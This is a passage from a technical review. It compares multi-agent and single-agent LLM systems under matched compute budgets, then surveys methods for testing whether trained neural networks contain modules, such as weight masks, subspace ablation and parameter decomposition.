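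The single agent could spend the whole cap in one call, while the multi-agent systems had to divide it. In the sequential system, a planner split the question into steps, workers handled them in order and an aggregator wrote the answer. In the roles system, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic worked on the whole question in parallel. In the debate, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In the ensemble, several workers answered independently and a judge chose among them. The average accuracies over all four models and both tests, in per cent, were:

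| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent clearly lost only at the 100-token cap, which Tran and Kiela discount because neither kind of system produces useful reasoning with so few tokens. It had the highest average at every larger cap, but its lead over the best multi-agent system shrank from three points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000. At large budgets, the results are therefore better evidence that several agents had no advantage than that one agent was better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the models, was a partial exception. With it,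 debate scored three to five points above the ordinary single agent on MuSiQue at every cap from 500 tokens upwards, although the differences were within statistical uncertainty.

Systems with the same token cap can use different numbers of tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent used about half as many thinking tokens on MuSiQue questions as the sequential system, but scored higher (33.1 per cent against 28.7). Asking the single agent to analyse the question at greater length before answering raised its score to 35.4 per cent.

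On those 1,175 questions, only the single agent was right on 124, and only the sequential system was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the sequential system's reasoning contained the correct answer but its final answer did not. In the other 101, the correct answer never appeared in its reasoning. Tran and Kiela attribute these failures to agents that explored too widely and drifted from the question. Messages that lose some of the question's constraints could explain this, but testing that directly would require comparing each message with what the next agent needed.

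### How much computation should the single model get?

Thinking tokens are only one resource. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies, including Tran and Kiela's, and sorted their comparisons by the kind of baseline that the multi-agent system faced:

- a single run of one model
- several independent runs, usually combined by a majority vote
- a single-agent system with the same limit on some resource, such as thinking tokens or iterations
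- a curve of accuracy against cost, which shows what one model achieves for a similar outlay

The multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the voting and resource-matched baselines combined. They were less accurate on average in all eight studies that had such a baseline. Most of these comparisons were with voting, where the mean gap was 5.1 points. The mean gap was only 1.2 points where researchers had matched a resource, and that figure comes from two studies.

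Whether the multi-agent system came out ahead often depended on the baseline. Among comparisons that used both a single run and a set of samples, 123 favoured the multi-agent system over the single run, but 53 of these advantages disappeared against the samples. Only 15 of those 53 advantages over the single run had been large enough to distinguish from chance, by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's main estimate of the noise.

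The exception was a study by Wunderlich and colleagues, the only one with a cost curve, in which the multi-agent systems were ahead by 0.020 on average. This average covers two configurations and was read from published plots at comparable compute, without question-by-question matching. The audit therefore classes both results as undetermined.

The audit's only author extracted the numbers with scripts and visual checks but did not verify every entry by hand. The nine studies are also not a representative sample. The author chose the first five without a search protocol, six are themselves sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Without that study, the mean difference shrinks to −0.029.

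All eight means are negative only if Tran and Kiela's sequential system counts as several agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers it one long chain of thought, but keeps it in the multi-agent group because its budget was matched. Without it, the mean for Tran and Kiela's study changes from −0.007 to +0.002. The audit is good evidence that weak baselines have inflated claims for multi-agent systems, but it can't show how often such systems help in general.

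Its accounting is useful however one interprets the average. If a single-agent baseline does as well as a debate without using more resources, the debate does not beat the best single-agent system at that budget. But a gain over a baseline can be credited to the debate only if the baseline used at least as many resources.

Suppose K agents answer in T rounds, counting the first, independent round, and in each later round every agent rereads its prompt and the other agents' latest answers. If completions make up a fraction r of the tokens in a single call, the debate uses as many tokens as

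k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples. For five agents, two rounds and r = ½, this gives 10 + 10 = 20. To see why, suppose a prompt and an answer each take 500 tokens. The first round costs 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 tokens. In the second, each agent also reads four answers of 500 tokens, so the round costs 5 × 3,000 = 15,000. The total of 20,000 would pay for 20 single samples, four times as many as the number of agents suggests. The formula treats reading and writing as equally expensive. If we count only the tokens written, the same debate costs as much as 10 samples.

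### Why a vote can beat a debate

The audit's clearest case is *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), which tested five copies of one small model on seven sets of questions, first with Qwen2.5-7B and then with Llama 3.1-8B. Averaged over all 14 combinations of model and question set, one run scored 0.670, a debate 0.715 and a majority vote over five samples 0.747. The vote counts the debaters' opening answers, so the agents would have scored about three points higher if they had stopped before reading one another's work. Comparing the debate only with one run would miss this loss and show a gain of 4.5 points.

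The vote also used far fewer resources. Choi and colleagues' debates had two rounds after the opening answers, which makes three rounds in the formula above. With r = ½, such a debate would use as many resources as 35 samples.

The vote's lead over debate varied widely between tasks. About two-thirds of its average lead comes from arithmetic, where Qwen scored 99 per cent by voting and 76 per cent after debate. On the remaining 12 combinations the lead averaged only about one point, and debate was ahead in six of them. But if a debate only matches the vote on its opening answers, the later rounds have added nothing. Longer debates did worse, with Qwen's average falling from 73.8 per cent after two rounds to 70.5 per cent after five.

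Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent keeps a count for each possible answer and adds one whenever a peer gives that answer. Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the correct answer is 0.6. A peer with the same belief gives the correct answer with probability 0.6, which raises the agent's belief to 4/6, or the wrong answer with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 3/6. The average new belief is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before. A process with this property is called a martingale.

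A majority vote, by contrast, is more accurate than its individual voters if their errors are independent. If five voters are each right 60 per cent of the time on a question with two possible answers, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time. If they all copy the same peer, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. Debate can therefore make the group less accurate without making its average member less accurate. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with Llama 3.1-8B, five debaters ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent samples.

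The martingale result depends on agents giving correct and incorrect answers equal weight. If good arguments persuade more often than bad ones, beliefs should move towards the truth. Choi and colleagues improved debates by giving correct answers more influence, but their debates without this change suggest that models of this size aren't good at giving correct answers more weight on their own.

### When several agents can help

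The data-processing argument assumes that one agent could have read everything. When the evidence starts out divided among agents, they may need to exchange messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example with three random bits, where the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise (their exclusive-or, or XOR). If three agents each see one bit, none of them can infer anything about the answer, and even two bits wouldn't help, because the third can always reverse the result. A vote among the agents would be right half the time, but if two of them send their bits to the third, it can answer correctly every time. A single agent that received all three bits would do equally well, so the need for several agents comes from whatever keeps the evidence apart, such as privacy rules.

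Agents also have to share what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1-8B a choice among four candidates. All the copies saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. Debating led the copies to the right candidate 18.2 per cent of the time and voting 7.7 per cent, both worse than random guessing. A single run given all the evidence was right 92.5 per cent of the time and used about a thirtieth of the debate's tokens. Every agent mentioned all its private criteria in only 6 per cent of cases.

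A context that is too long or noisy for one model could have a similar effect to divided evidence, because the model can't use all of it. Tran and Kiela tested a version of this by corrupting the context of MuSiQue questions for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential system was clearly better at 70 per cent. Masking tokens produced a similar reversal, but deleting them did not. The single agent stayed ahead throughout when they added irrelevant sentences on related topics, which is probably the closest of these tests to an overlong document. The experiment supports dividing the work when the text is badly corrupted, but is weaker evidence for dividing it just because the text is long.

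Their questions did not involve tools. A web search brings in evidence that was not in the original context, and several agents can search at the same time. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs on six sets of tool-using tasks, with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The designs were independent agents, agents under an orchestrator, agents that discuss the task as peers, and a hybrid of the last two. On five of the task sets, the average success rates in per cent were:

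| Task | Single agent | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (orchestrator) |
| Web browsing | 31.8 | 34.7 (peers) |
| Business tasks with 16 tools | 62.9 | 66.4 (peers) |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) |

On the sixth, which involved terminal commands, independent agents gained less than a point and agents under an orchestrator lost almost seven.

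The financial tasks split naturally into parallel work. One agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third operations, while an orchestrator combined their findings. Crafting steps have to happen in order. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, move the blocks into place and craft it. The orchestrated system assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all the agents could already see. Having many tools was also not enough to justify using several agents. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, inefficient coordination hurts performance more as the number of tools rises.

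Some of the 28-point gain in the financial result may come from extra computation. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations, but they also report that multi-agent systems needed 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget to reach the same performance. Equal tokens may be the wrong standard for parallel work, though, since a user who needs the analysis quickly might gladly pay for more tokens.

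Kim and colleagues also estimate that additional agents begin to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. This agrees with the reply to Yudkowsky that better agents strengthen the case for a more unified system. The 45 per cent threshold is only a rough guide, because peer discussion helped on the business tasks even though the single agent already scored 62.9 per cent, and the full statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in held-out results.

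*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports a later test of the threshold on agents that serve simulated users under a written policy. The single agent was better at every level of capability and cost much less. Users reveal what they want turn by turn, which makes it hard to divide the work in advance. But the multi-agent system was also seriously handicapped, because its planner could not see the tools' specifications, and the agent that could see them carried out as issued only 25 per cent of the planner's orders to change data. Only two test conditions were clearly below the threshold, so the study is better evidence about this system than about whether coordination helps weak agents.

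### Why these scores don't reveal internal modules

All these experiments concern inference, when a trained model answers questions. Researchers varied how many times they called the models and what each call could read, but didn't change the weights. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the same two models scored 67.0, 71.5 or 74.7 per cent depending on how the calls were arranged. Any modules in those models were the same in all three arrangements, so the differences in score can't show whether the models contain modules.

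If a single agent outperforms a multi-agent system, that doesn't show that it contains a separate planner and checker. The data-processing argument considers only how the model turns context into an answer, so it applies equally whether the model has specialized parts or every part does a little of everything. Yudkowsky's claim is about training, but even if gradient descent can build all the useful structure of a multi-agent system into one network, that structure need not consist of modules, let alone several agents. The same caution applies to AgentArk, which trains one model to reproduce the benefits of multi-agent debate. Engineers can learn what a critic's calls contribute to a pipeline by removing the critic. To learn whether a single model contains a critic, they would have to ablate parts of the network.

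## How can one tell whether a trained network is modular?

Before researchers can ablate a part of a network, they have to decide what counts as a part. They can group neurons by their connections, search for the weights that a function depends on, look for separate directions in activation space, or split the weights into components. Any of these methods can miss real modules, and some can produce spurious ones.

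### Clusters in the wiring

Graph clustering treats neurons as nodes and connections as edges, and searches for structurally modular groups. It usually scores a grouping by Q. Suppose the graph has m edges, so there are 2m edge ends. Let L be the number of edges inside a group and d the number of edge ends at its nodes. Then

Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

where the sum runs over the groups. The first term is the fraction of edges inside the group. The second is the fraction we would expect there if someone cut every edge in half and rejoined the halves at random.

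Two triangles joined by one edge have 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 edges. Each triangle contains 3 of them and has 7 of the 14 edge ends, so

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 2 × (0.429 − 0.250) ≈ 0.36

Putting all six nodes in one group gives a Q of zero. Dividing them into three pairs, one of which spans the bridge, gives only 0.08. A clustering algorithm tries many groupings and keeps the one with the highest Q. Béna and Goodman note that Q can't exceed 1 − 1/g for g equal groups. The limit for two groups is therefore 0.5, so 0.36 is high.

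Béna and Goodman's networks with a modularity score (Q) of 0.35 still showed little or no specialisation. Q depends only on where the connections are, not on the signals they carry. Béna and Goodman fixed the fraction of links between the two groups in advance, so training did not change a network's Q, even though the untrained network could do nothing useful.

Dense wiring within a group doesn't show that its neurons share a function. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, point out that two functions can use the same units but different weights. On this view, the weights do the computing and a unit mostly passes signals along. Suppose a neuron receives one set of connections that matters for addition and another for multiplication. Clustering would put the neuron in a single group, but cutting the first set might stop the network from adding while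 leaving it able to multiply. Clustering can therefore suggest which groups to ablate, but it can't show what they do.

### Learning which weights a function needs

Csordás and colleagues start from a function instead, and search for the weights that perform it. Their method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a narrower function, such as addition in a network that can both add and multiply, and collect examples that need only that function.
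3. Give each weight a score l, and keep the weight with probability 1/(1 + e^(−l)). This probability starts at 0.9.
4. For each batch of examples, draw a random set of weights to keep, set the others to zero and measure the error. Use the gradient to adjust the scores and leave the weights alone.
5. Add a penalty that pushes every score down, so that a weight tends to survive only if the function needs it.
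6. Keep the weights whose final probability is above one half. These are the candidate module.

Keeping or dropping a weight is a discrete choice, so it blocks the gradient just as sampling a word does. Csordás and colleagues therefore make the discrete choice when they run the network, but use the gradient of a smooth approximation when they adjust the scores. They keep the mask all-or-nothing because rescaling weights could create a function the original network didn't have.

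Researchers can use a mask to keep only the weights that may form a module for a chosen function. They then test these weights on that function and on a different one. They also invert the mask, which removes the candidate module and keeps everything else. If the module is exclusive to its function, the remaining network should fail at that function and still perform the other.

One test for specialisation trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers and output the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, which encourages a network to share weights between them. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the hidden layers, so the networks specialised to some degree.

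The amount of overlap is hard to interpret, because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If addition used 100 weights and multiplication used those 100 plus another 280, the shared weights would be 26 per cent of the weights used for either task but 100 per cent of those used for addition. Csordás and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in accuracy.

### One function, learned twice

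A well-organised network might also be expected to use the same module wherever it needs the same function. To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, again keeping the last two digits, with separate input and output units for each sum. One adder could do both jobs. They tested a feedforward network, which processed one pair at a time, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries an internal state from step to step and could have used one adder twice. The mean accuracies, in per cent, were:

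| Weights kept | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Everything except that mask | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for c + d | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Everything except that mask | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

With all the weights for the first sum removed, the LSTM still got the second sum right every time, compared with 1 per cent of the time for guessing, so it had learned addition twice. Its two adders pass a strict test of separation, but they do the same thing and are separated by where their inputs arrive and where their outputs go.

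The same tendency appeared when a network learned to recognise handwritten digits under a series of pixel scramblings. Only its first layer needed to change between scramblings, but it shared few later weights between them until it ran out of free ones. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because an ordinary network has no separate mechanism for moving data. It has to use weights to bring a second input to an existing adder, and those weights usually change the data.

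Csordás and colleagues also looked for reuse in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on every kind of command, then trained masks on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks did badly on longer commands with "jump", and in the LSTM the mask had removed almost half the output-layer weights for that move. They conclude that the networks had probably learned separate patterns for different combinations instead of reusable rules.

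Another explanation is possible, because the penalty removes any weight that isn't needed for the mask's training examples. A network might contain both a general rule and a shortcut for "jump" alone that uses fewer weights, and the mask would keep the shortcut and discard the rule. The double-addition result is stronger evidence because it shows directly what each network can do after it loses one adder. But it comes from small networks on an artificial task, so it doesn't establish that large language models also fail to reuse functions.

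### Masks that work on untrained networks

Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training. A network with only 1,000 weights has 2^1000 possible masks, or about 10^301, and some of them may produce a network that performs a task well by chance. Researchers have found masks that turn randomly initialised networks into good classifiers. Finding a mask that works is therefore not enough to show that the network's original training created a module.

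A masked network's accuracy may be largely a product of the search for the mask. The control is to run the same search on an untrained network with the same architecture, and the difference between the two results is the evidence about training. Béna and Goodman did this for their digit networks and found that masks performed substantially better on the trained ones.

Inverted masks are less vulnerable to this objection. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask only to compute a + b, then inverted it. The remaining weights computed c + d perfectly. The search for the mask did not favour leaving behind weights that could do this, so the ability must have come from the original training.

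Retraining a network's output layer causes a similar problem. Béna and Goodman wanted to know whether each half of a network could identify a digit by itself, but a new output layer could identify the digit well even when the recurrent weights were random. The activity of 100 neurons retained so much of the original image that the output layer could recognize the digit itself. They solved this by forcing the activity through five neurons, enough to convey which digit it was but too few to convey much of the image.

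### Two ablations and four accuracies

Saha and colleagues found a clear double dissociation in recurrent networks that received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time. A context signal told the network which of the two to judge, and each judgement had two possible answers. Saha and colleagues divided the network's activity into a motion subspace, a colour subspace and a remainder, and removed each in turn. The mean accuracies over their networks, in per cent, were:

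| Ablation | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion subspace | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour subspace | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Remainder | 72.4 | 72.0 |

Removing the motion subspace reduced performance on motion judgements almost to chance, but lowered performance on colour judgements by only 3.6 points. Removing the colour subspace instead impaired colour judgements far more than motion judgements. Removing the remainder lowered performance on each task by about 15 points, so it contains something both tasks use. Someone who tested only motion after removing the remainder might have mistaken it for part of a motion module.

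Saha and colleagues summarise such results with a double dissociation index, which is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended losses, or zero if the difference is negative. Here the intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended losses are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278.

Now suppose another network does a hard task and an easy task, with these accuracies:

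| Ablation | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| Part A | 55 | 88 |
| Part B | 50 | 60 |

Ablating part A lowers the score on the hard task by 35 points and on the easy task by 2. Ablating part B, the supposed module for the easy task, lowers the score on the hard task by 40 points and on the easy task by only 30. The intended losses are 35 and 30, and the larger unintended loss is 40, so the index is zero. Almost any damage may lower the score on the hard task, and the first ablation, which looks highly selective on its own, could not have revealed this.

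The index depends on the task as well as the network. In the motion and colour networks, accuracy can fall only 37 points, from 87.2 per cent to the level of guessing, so an index of 0.278 is about three-quarters of what we could expect from a perfect separation. Accuracy can fall further on a task with many possible answers, so an index of 0.28 there would indicate a much weaker separation.

### Mixed selectivity and superposition

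Neuroscientists say that a neuron has mixed selectivity when it responds to a combination of task variables, such as motion and colour. The functions of a network with such neurons may still occupy separate subspaces, as in the earlier example of two neurons that carry a sum and a difference.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a layer with two dimensions can represent five features as arrows spaced 72 degrees apart. The arrows can't all be perpendicular, so the features interfere. If only one feature is active, with a strength of 1, a reading along a neighbouring arrow gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, instead of zero. The network can suppress such small readings with a threshold, as long as few features are active at once.

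Features in a layer with mixed selectivity may therefore still be cleanly separable along another set of directions. Superposition limits this separation, because five features cannot each have an independent axis in a two-dimensional layer, whichever directions are chosen. Neither condition determines whether two whole computations are separable, because each may use many features and the two computations may overlap only slightly.

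### Rotations and linear maps

To look for separation beyond individual neurons, Saha and colleagues multiply a network's activity h by a matrix Q (not the clustering score) and divide the result into one block for each function and a remainder. They allow three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the one before:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons.
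- A rotation can mix neurons, but it preserves lengths and angles.
- A bounded linear map can also stretch and shear the space, up to a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others.

A linear map can separate two functions whose directions aren't perpendicular, which a rotation can't do. Suppose a network stores one function's value, a, along the direction (1, 0) and the other's, b, along (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees away. Deleting everything along b's direction also removes part of a, leaving 87 per cent of its length. Rotating the space first doesn't help, because the angle stays at 60 degrees. But researchers can use a linear map to move the two directions to perpendicular axes, set b to zero and then reverse the map, which leaves a unchanged.

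For the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train the matrix so that a simple readout can perform task A from one block and task B from the other. Then, at every time step of new trials, they apply the matrix, set one block to zero, undo the transformation and let the network continue. This changes the network's computation without changing its original weights.

One set of networks had 256 units and learned 11 tasks. The main comparison was between responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks used the softplus activation function, a smooth ramp that never goes below zero, and others used tanh, which squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. The dissociation indices were:

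| Parts removed | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the first row, Saha and colleagues assigned neurons to tasks by how much their activity varied during each one. Learning a better assignment raised the tanh score only to 0.08. An earlier team had concluded from the activity of individual neurons that tanh networks lacked modular structure. These results suggest that the team missed structure lying along directions in activity space that don't line up with individual neurons.

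In the networks that judged motion and colour, the index was near zero for sets of neurons and for rotations, and only a linear map separated the two functions. Saha and colleagues also found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion evidence well, but deleting it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The separation appeared only when they removed subspaces of several dimensions.

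Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation. But the softplus networks scored 0.73 with a rotation and 0.70 with a linear map. Saha and colleagues' search evidently doesn't always find the best separation, so a low index can result from a poor search even when the network is modular.

### Retrieval is weaker evidence than ablation

Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for content and style in vision models, and for grammar and meaning in language models. In these models, they tested whether similar inputs lay close together in the right subspace. They didn't ablate the models to measure what the models could still do.

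For vision, the researchers rendered 100 scenes in 100 artistic styles and checked which images lay nearest to each image. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share its style as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace. Its neighbours in the content subspace were 5.3 times as likely to share its content as those in the style subspace. When the researchers could only regroup neurons, without a linear map, both ratios were close to 1, which means style and content were not separated. In the ResNet family, the separation was weak even with a linear map.

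For language, each sentence had some counterparts with the same meaning and others with the same grammatical pattern but different words. More flexible maps produced a similar improvement in models such as Pythia 410M and GPT-2 XL. Paraphrases often share words, which may partly explain the result for meaning.

The paper shows dissociation under ablation only in the recurrent networks, although its abstract describes all these subspaces that way. Retrieval, like a probe, shows that information is present in a convenient form, but not that the model relies on the style subspace to recognise style or the grammar subspace to write grammatically. Saha and colleagues suggest behavioural tests of the vision and language models as a next step.

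### Can a flexible map find modules anywhere?

A linear map on 256 units has 65,536 adjustable parameters, so it might create a separation rather than reveal one already in the network. Saha and colleagues tested this in several ways.

The first test replaced each learned map for the motion and colour networks with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions. The learned maps had a mean index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for the random ones. Distorting the space is therefore not enough to produce the higher index, but this test is easy to pass because a random direction is unlikely to line up with either function.

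They then kept the learning procedure but shuffled the correct answers, and the index fell to 0.010. So the procedure can't separate arbitrary labels, but it might still force a separation between two real functions that share parts of the network.

The most informative control used pairs of related tasks. For example, one task was to report the stronger of two stimuli, and related tasks either put a delay between the stimuli or added a second set of inputs to ignore. The learning procedure had real answers to work from and as much freedom as before, but even its best linear maps scored no more than 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. The procedure therefore failed to separate tasks that probably share a computation, although it had separated tasks with little in common.

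A comparable test on vision models gave a similar result. The procedure separated the content of stylised digits from their style. As expected, it couldn't separate an image's content from the digit it showed, because the content determines the digit. These controls make it unlikely that the linear map created the main results. However, some of the vision maps stretched certain directions around 10,000 times as much as others, so they may have amplified differences that are tiny in the model's own activity.

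### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into parts, rather than dividing its representations into subspaces. Researchers can use it without naming the functions in advance.

Suppose a layer doubles its first input and triples its second. We could write its weight matrix as the sum of one component that doubles the first input and another that triples the second. When the second input is zero, deleting the second component wouldn't change the output. We could also split the matrix into two identical halves, but then every example would need both. Parameter decomposition favors the first split because it uses fewer components per example.

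*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) turned this preference into a training method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method splits a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and as few as possible should be active on any input. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the top few components and adjusts them until they reproduce the original output.

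Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks where they thought they knew which components it should find. In the first, it found one component for each of five features in superposition in two dimensions. It also found components for 100 simple functions that the second network computed with only 50 neurons, and for those in the third network, where the neurons were spread over two layers.

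The method was hard to use on anything larger. Each component was as big as the whole network, the researchers had to guess in advance how many components an input would need, and gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these full-sized components with rank-one matrices, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. A 768-by-768 matrix contains 589,824 numbers, but a rank-one matrix of that size needs only 1,536. A small auxiliary network predicts how important each component is for a given input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each component by a random number between its importance and 1. If a component has zero importance, the output should stay the same whether the component is removed, kept or scaled down. A penalty pushes the predicted importances down.

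This version recovered the known features almost exactly, including 40 features in 10 dimensions. Its result for one of the toy networks also differed from the earlier method's. Attribution-based decomposition had split the output matrix of the 100-function network into about 100 components, but the stochastic method found 50 pieces that always worked together and so amounted to one component. Bushnaq and colleagues think a poor guess about the number of active components made the earlier result wrong. They also say they had been unsure what the right answer for that matrix was. So even in a toy network, researchers may not have an independent way to check which parts are real.

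### From toy networks to a small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), applied parameter decomposition to all of a language model except the matrices that convert tokens to and from internal states. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The method found about 10,000 active rank-one components, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in the text.

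This version adds an adversary to the random ablations. Suppose one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so someone who only tested them together could wrongly conclude that both are unnecessary, even though deleting either one alone changes the output by 5. The adversary searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal does the most damage, and training makes the decomposition more robust to that removal.

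Many components had a recognisable role. One in the second layer's attention responded to the word "it", and another to coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but". A pair of components helped several attention heads look back at recent tokens. Removing one member of this pair sharply reduced attention to those tokens, while removing other components of its kind had little effect. A search that treated each head as a possible module would have split this function across several heads.

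The components reproduce the model only approximately. The original model had a prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 2.71. With all the components switched on, the error was 2.72, but with only those classified as important, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance. The original model had errors in that range after about 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The remaining components therefore affect performance, even though the method labels most of them unnecessary on any given input.

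The decomposition also failed against a more persistent adversary. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the original's, which is zero when the two agree, was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks may not be desirable, but some combinations of the supposedly unused components still can't be removed without changing the predictions.

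The method also assumes some modularity from the start, since it searches for a description in which each input uses few components. The evidence for modularity is how well such a description works. Most of these components are far smaller than anything we would call a planner or a checker. The researchers developed a way to cluster them into larger units but rarely used it, so the results are more informative about the model's smallest working parts than about any large modules.

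Another method takes less compute and has been used on much larger models, one matrix at a time. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices of mostly zeros, so each unit between the two reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They used the method on single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and on all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 Small, which required some further training.

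Yan and colleagues rank a network's units by how much they contribute to a task, such as choosing a pronoun of the right gender. They then use new examples to test whether the top units are sufficient and necessary for the task. These tests can show that the units matter for the task, but not that they form a module for it, because removing them might damage many other tasks equally.

### What a claim of modularity needs

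Researchers should compare the effect of removing the proposed module with the effect of removing the same number of random weights. Suppose the module contains 5 per cent of a network's weights, and removing it lowers the network's arithmetic score by 30 points. If removing a random 5 per cent lowers the score by 28, the module has little special connection with arithmetic. The random weights should come from the same layers as the module, because some layers may be more fragile than others.

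Researchers should also test more than two functions. Saha and colleagues' main comparison covered only two of the 11 tasks their networks had learned. A subspace that passes the test for one pair of tasks could still be essential to several others, which would make it a shared resource rather than a module.

Any search that learns from data, whether for masks or subspaces, needs an untrained network as a comparison and new examples for the final test. A random vision network may already place images with similar textures close together, so a style subspace in a trained model is informative only if it separates styles better than one found in a random network.

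A finding of modularity shouldn't depend on arbitrary choices in the analysis. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of components available to their decomposition from half the original number to four times as many, and the number the language model used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With two rival methods, the number of components used grew almost in proportion to the number available, which suggests that the researchers' settings partly determined how many they found. The result can also depend on how a part is removed, so Yan and colleagues repeated some of their ablations, setting units to zero instead of their average.

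Writing a network's weights in a new form can also make the network look simpler than it is. Yan and colleagues checked for this by factorising matrices exactly, without making them sparse, and found that factorising alone didn't account for their smaller circuits.

A search that finds no modules also needs a control. Researchers could build a network from two independent parts, use a random rotation to mix the parts' activity without changing the network's behaviour, and see whether their method recovers the parts. If it can't, its failure to find modules in an ordinary network is very weak evidence that the network has none.

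## Does weight sparsity make a single network modular?

Researchers usually look for modules in networks that were not trained to be modular. They can also change the training, most simply by limiting the number of connections. When training penalizes every connection, it tends to remove links between computations that have little to do with each other. It also tends to merge whatever several computations have in common, which makes the modules less separate. Weight sparsity therefore encourages some kinds of modularity but doesn't guarantee it.

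### Why the training error alone doesn't favour modules

An ordinary training error depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks that reach the same outputs in different ways have the same error. Suppose a network has to copy two numbers, a and b, through two hidden neurons. It could send a through one neuron and b through the other, using four connections with a weight of 1. Or it could mix them into a scaled sum and difference, as in the earlier two-neuron example, using eight connections with weights of about 0.71 or −0.71. Both versions copy perfectly, as do infinitely many other mixtures, so minimizing the error doesn't favor the version that keeps the numbers apart.

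Two sets of evolutionary simulations suggested what might make networks modular. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed that modular networks can evolve when the goal keeps changing so that each new goal combines the same subproblems differently (recounted in Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026, *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*). In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson showed that selection that penalizes connections can also produce modular networks.

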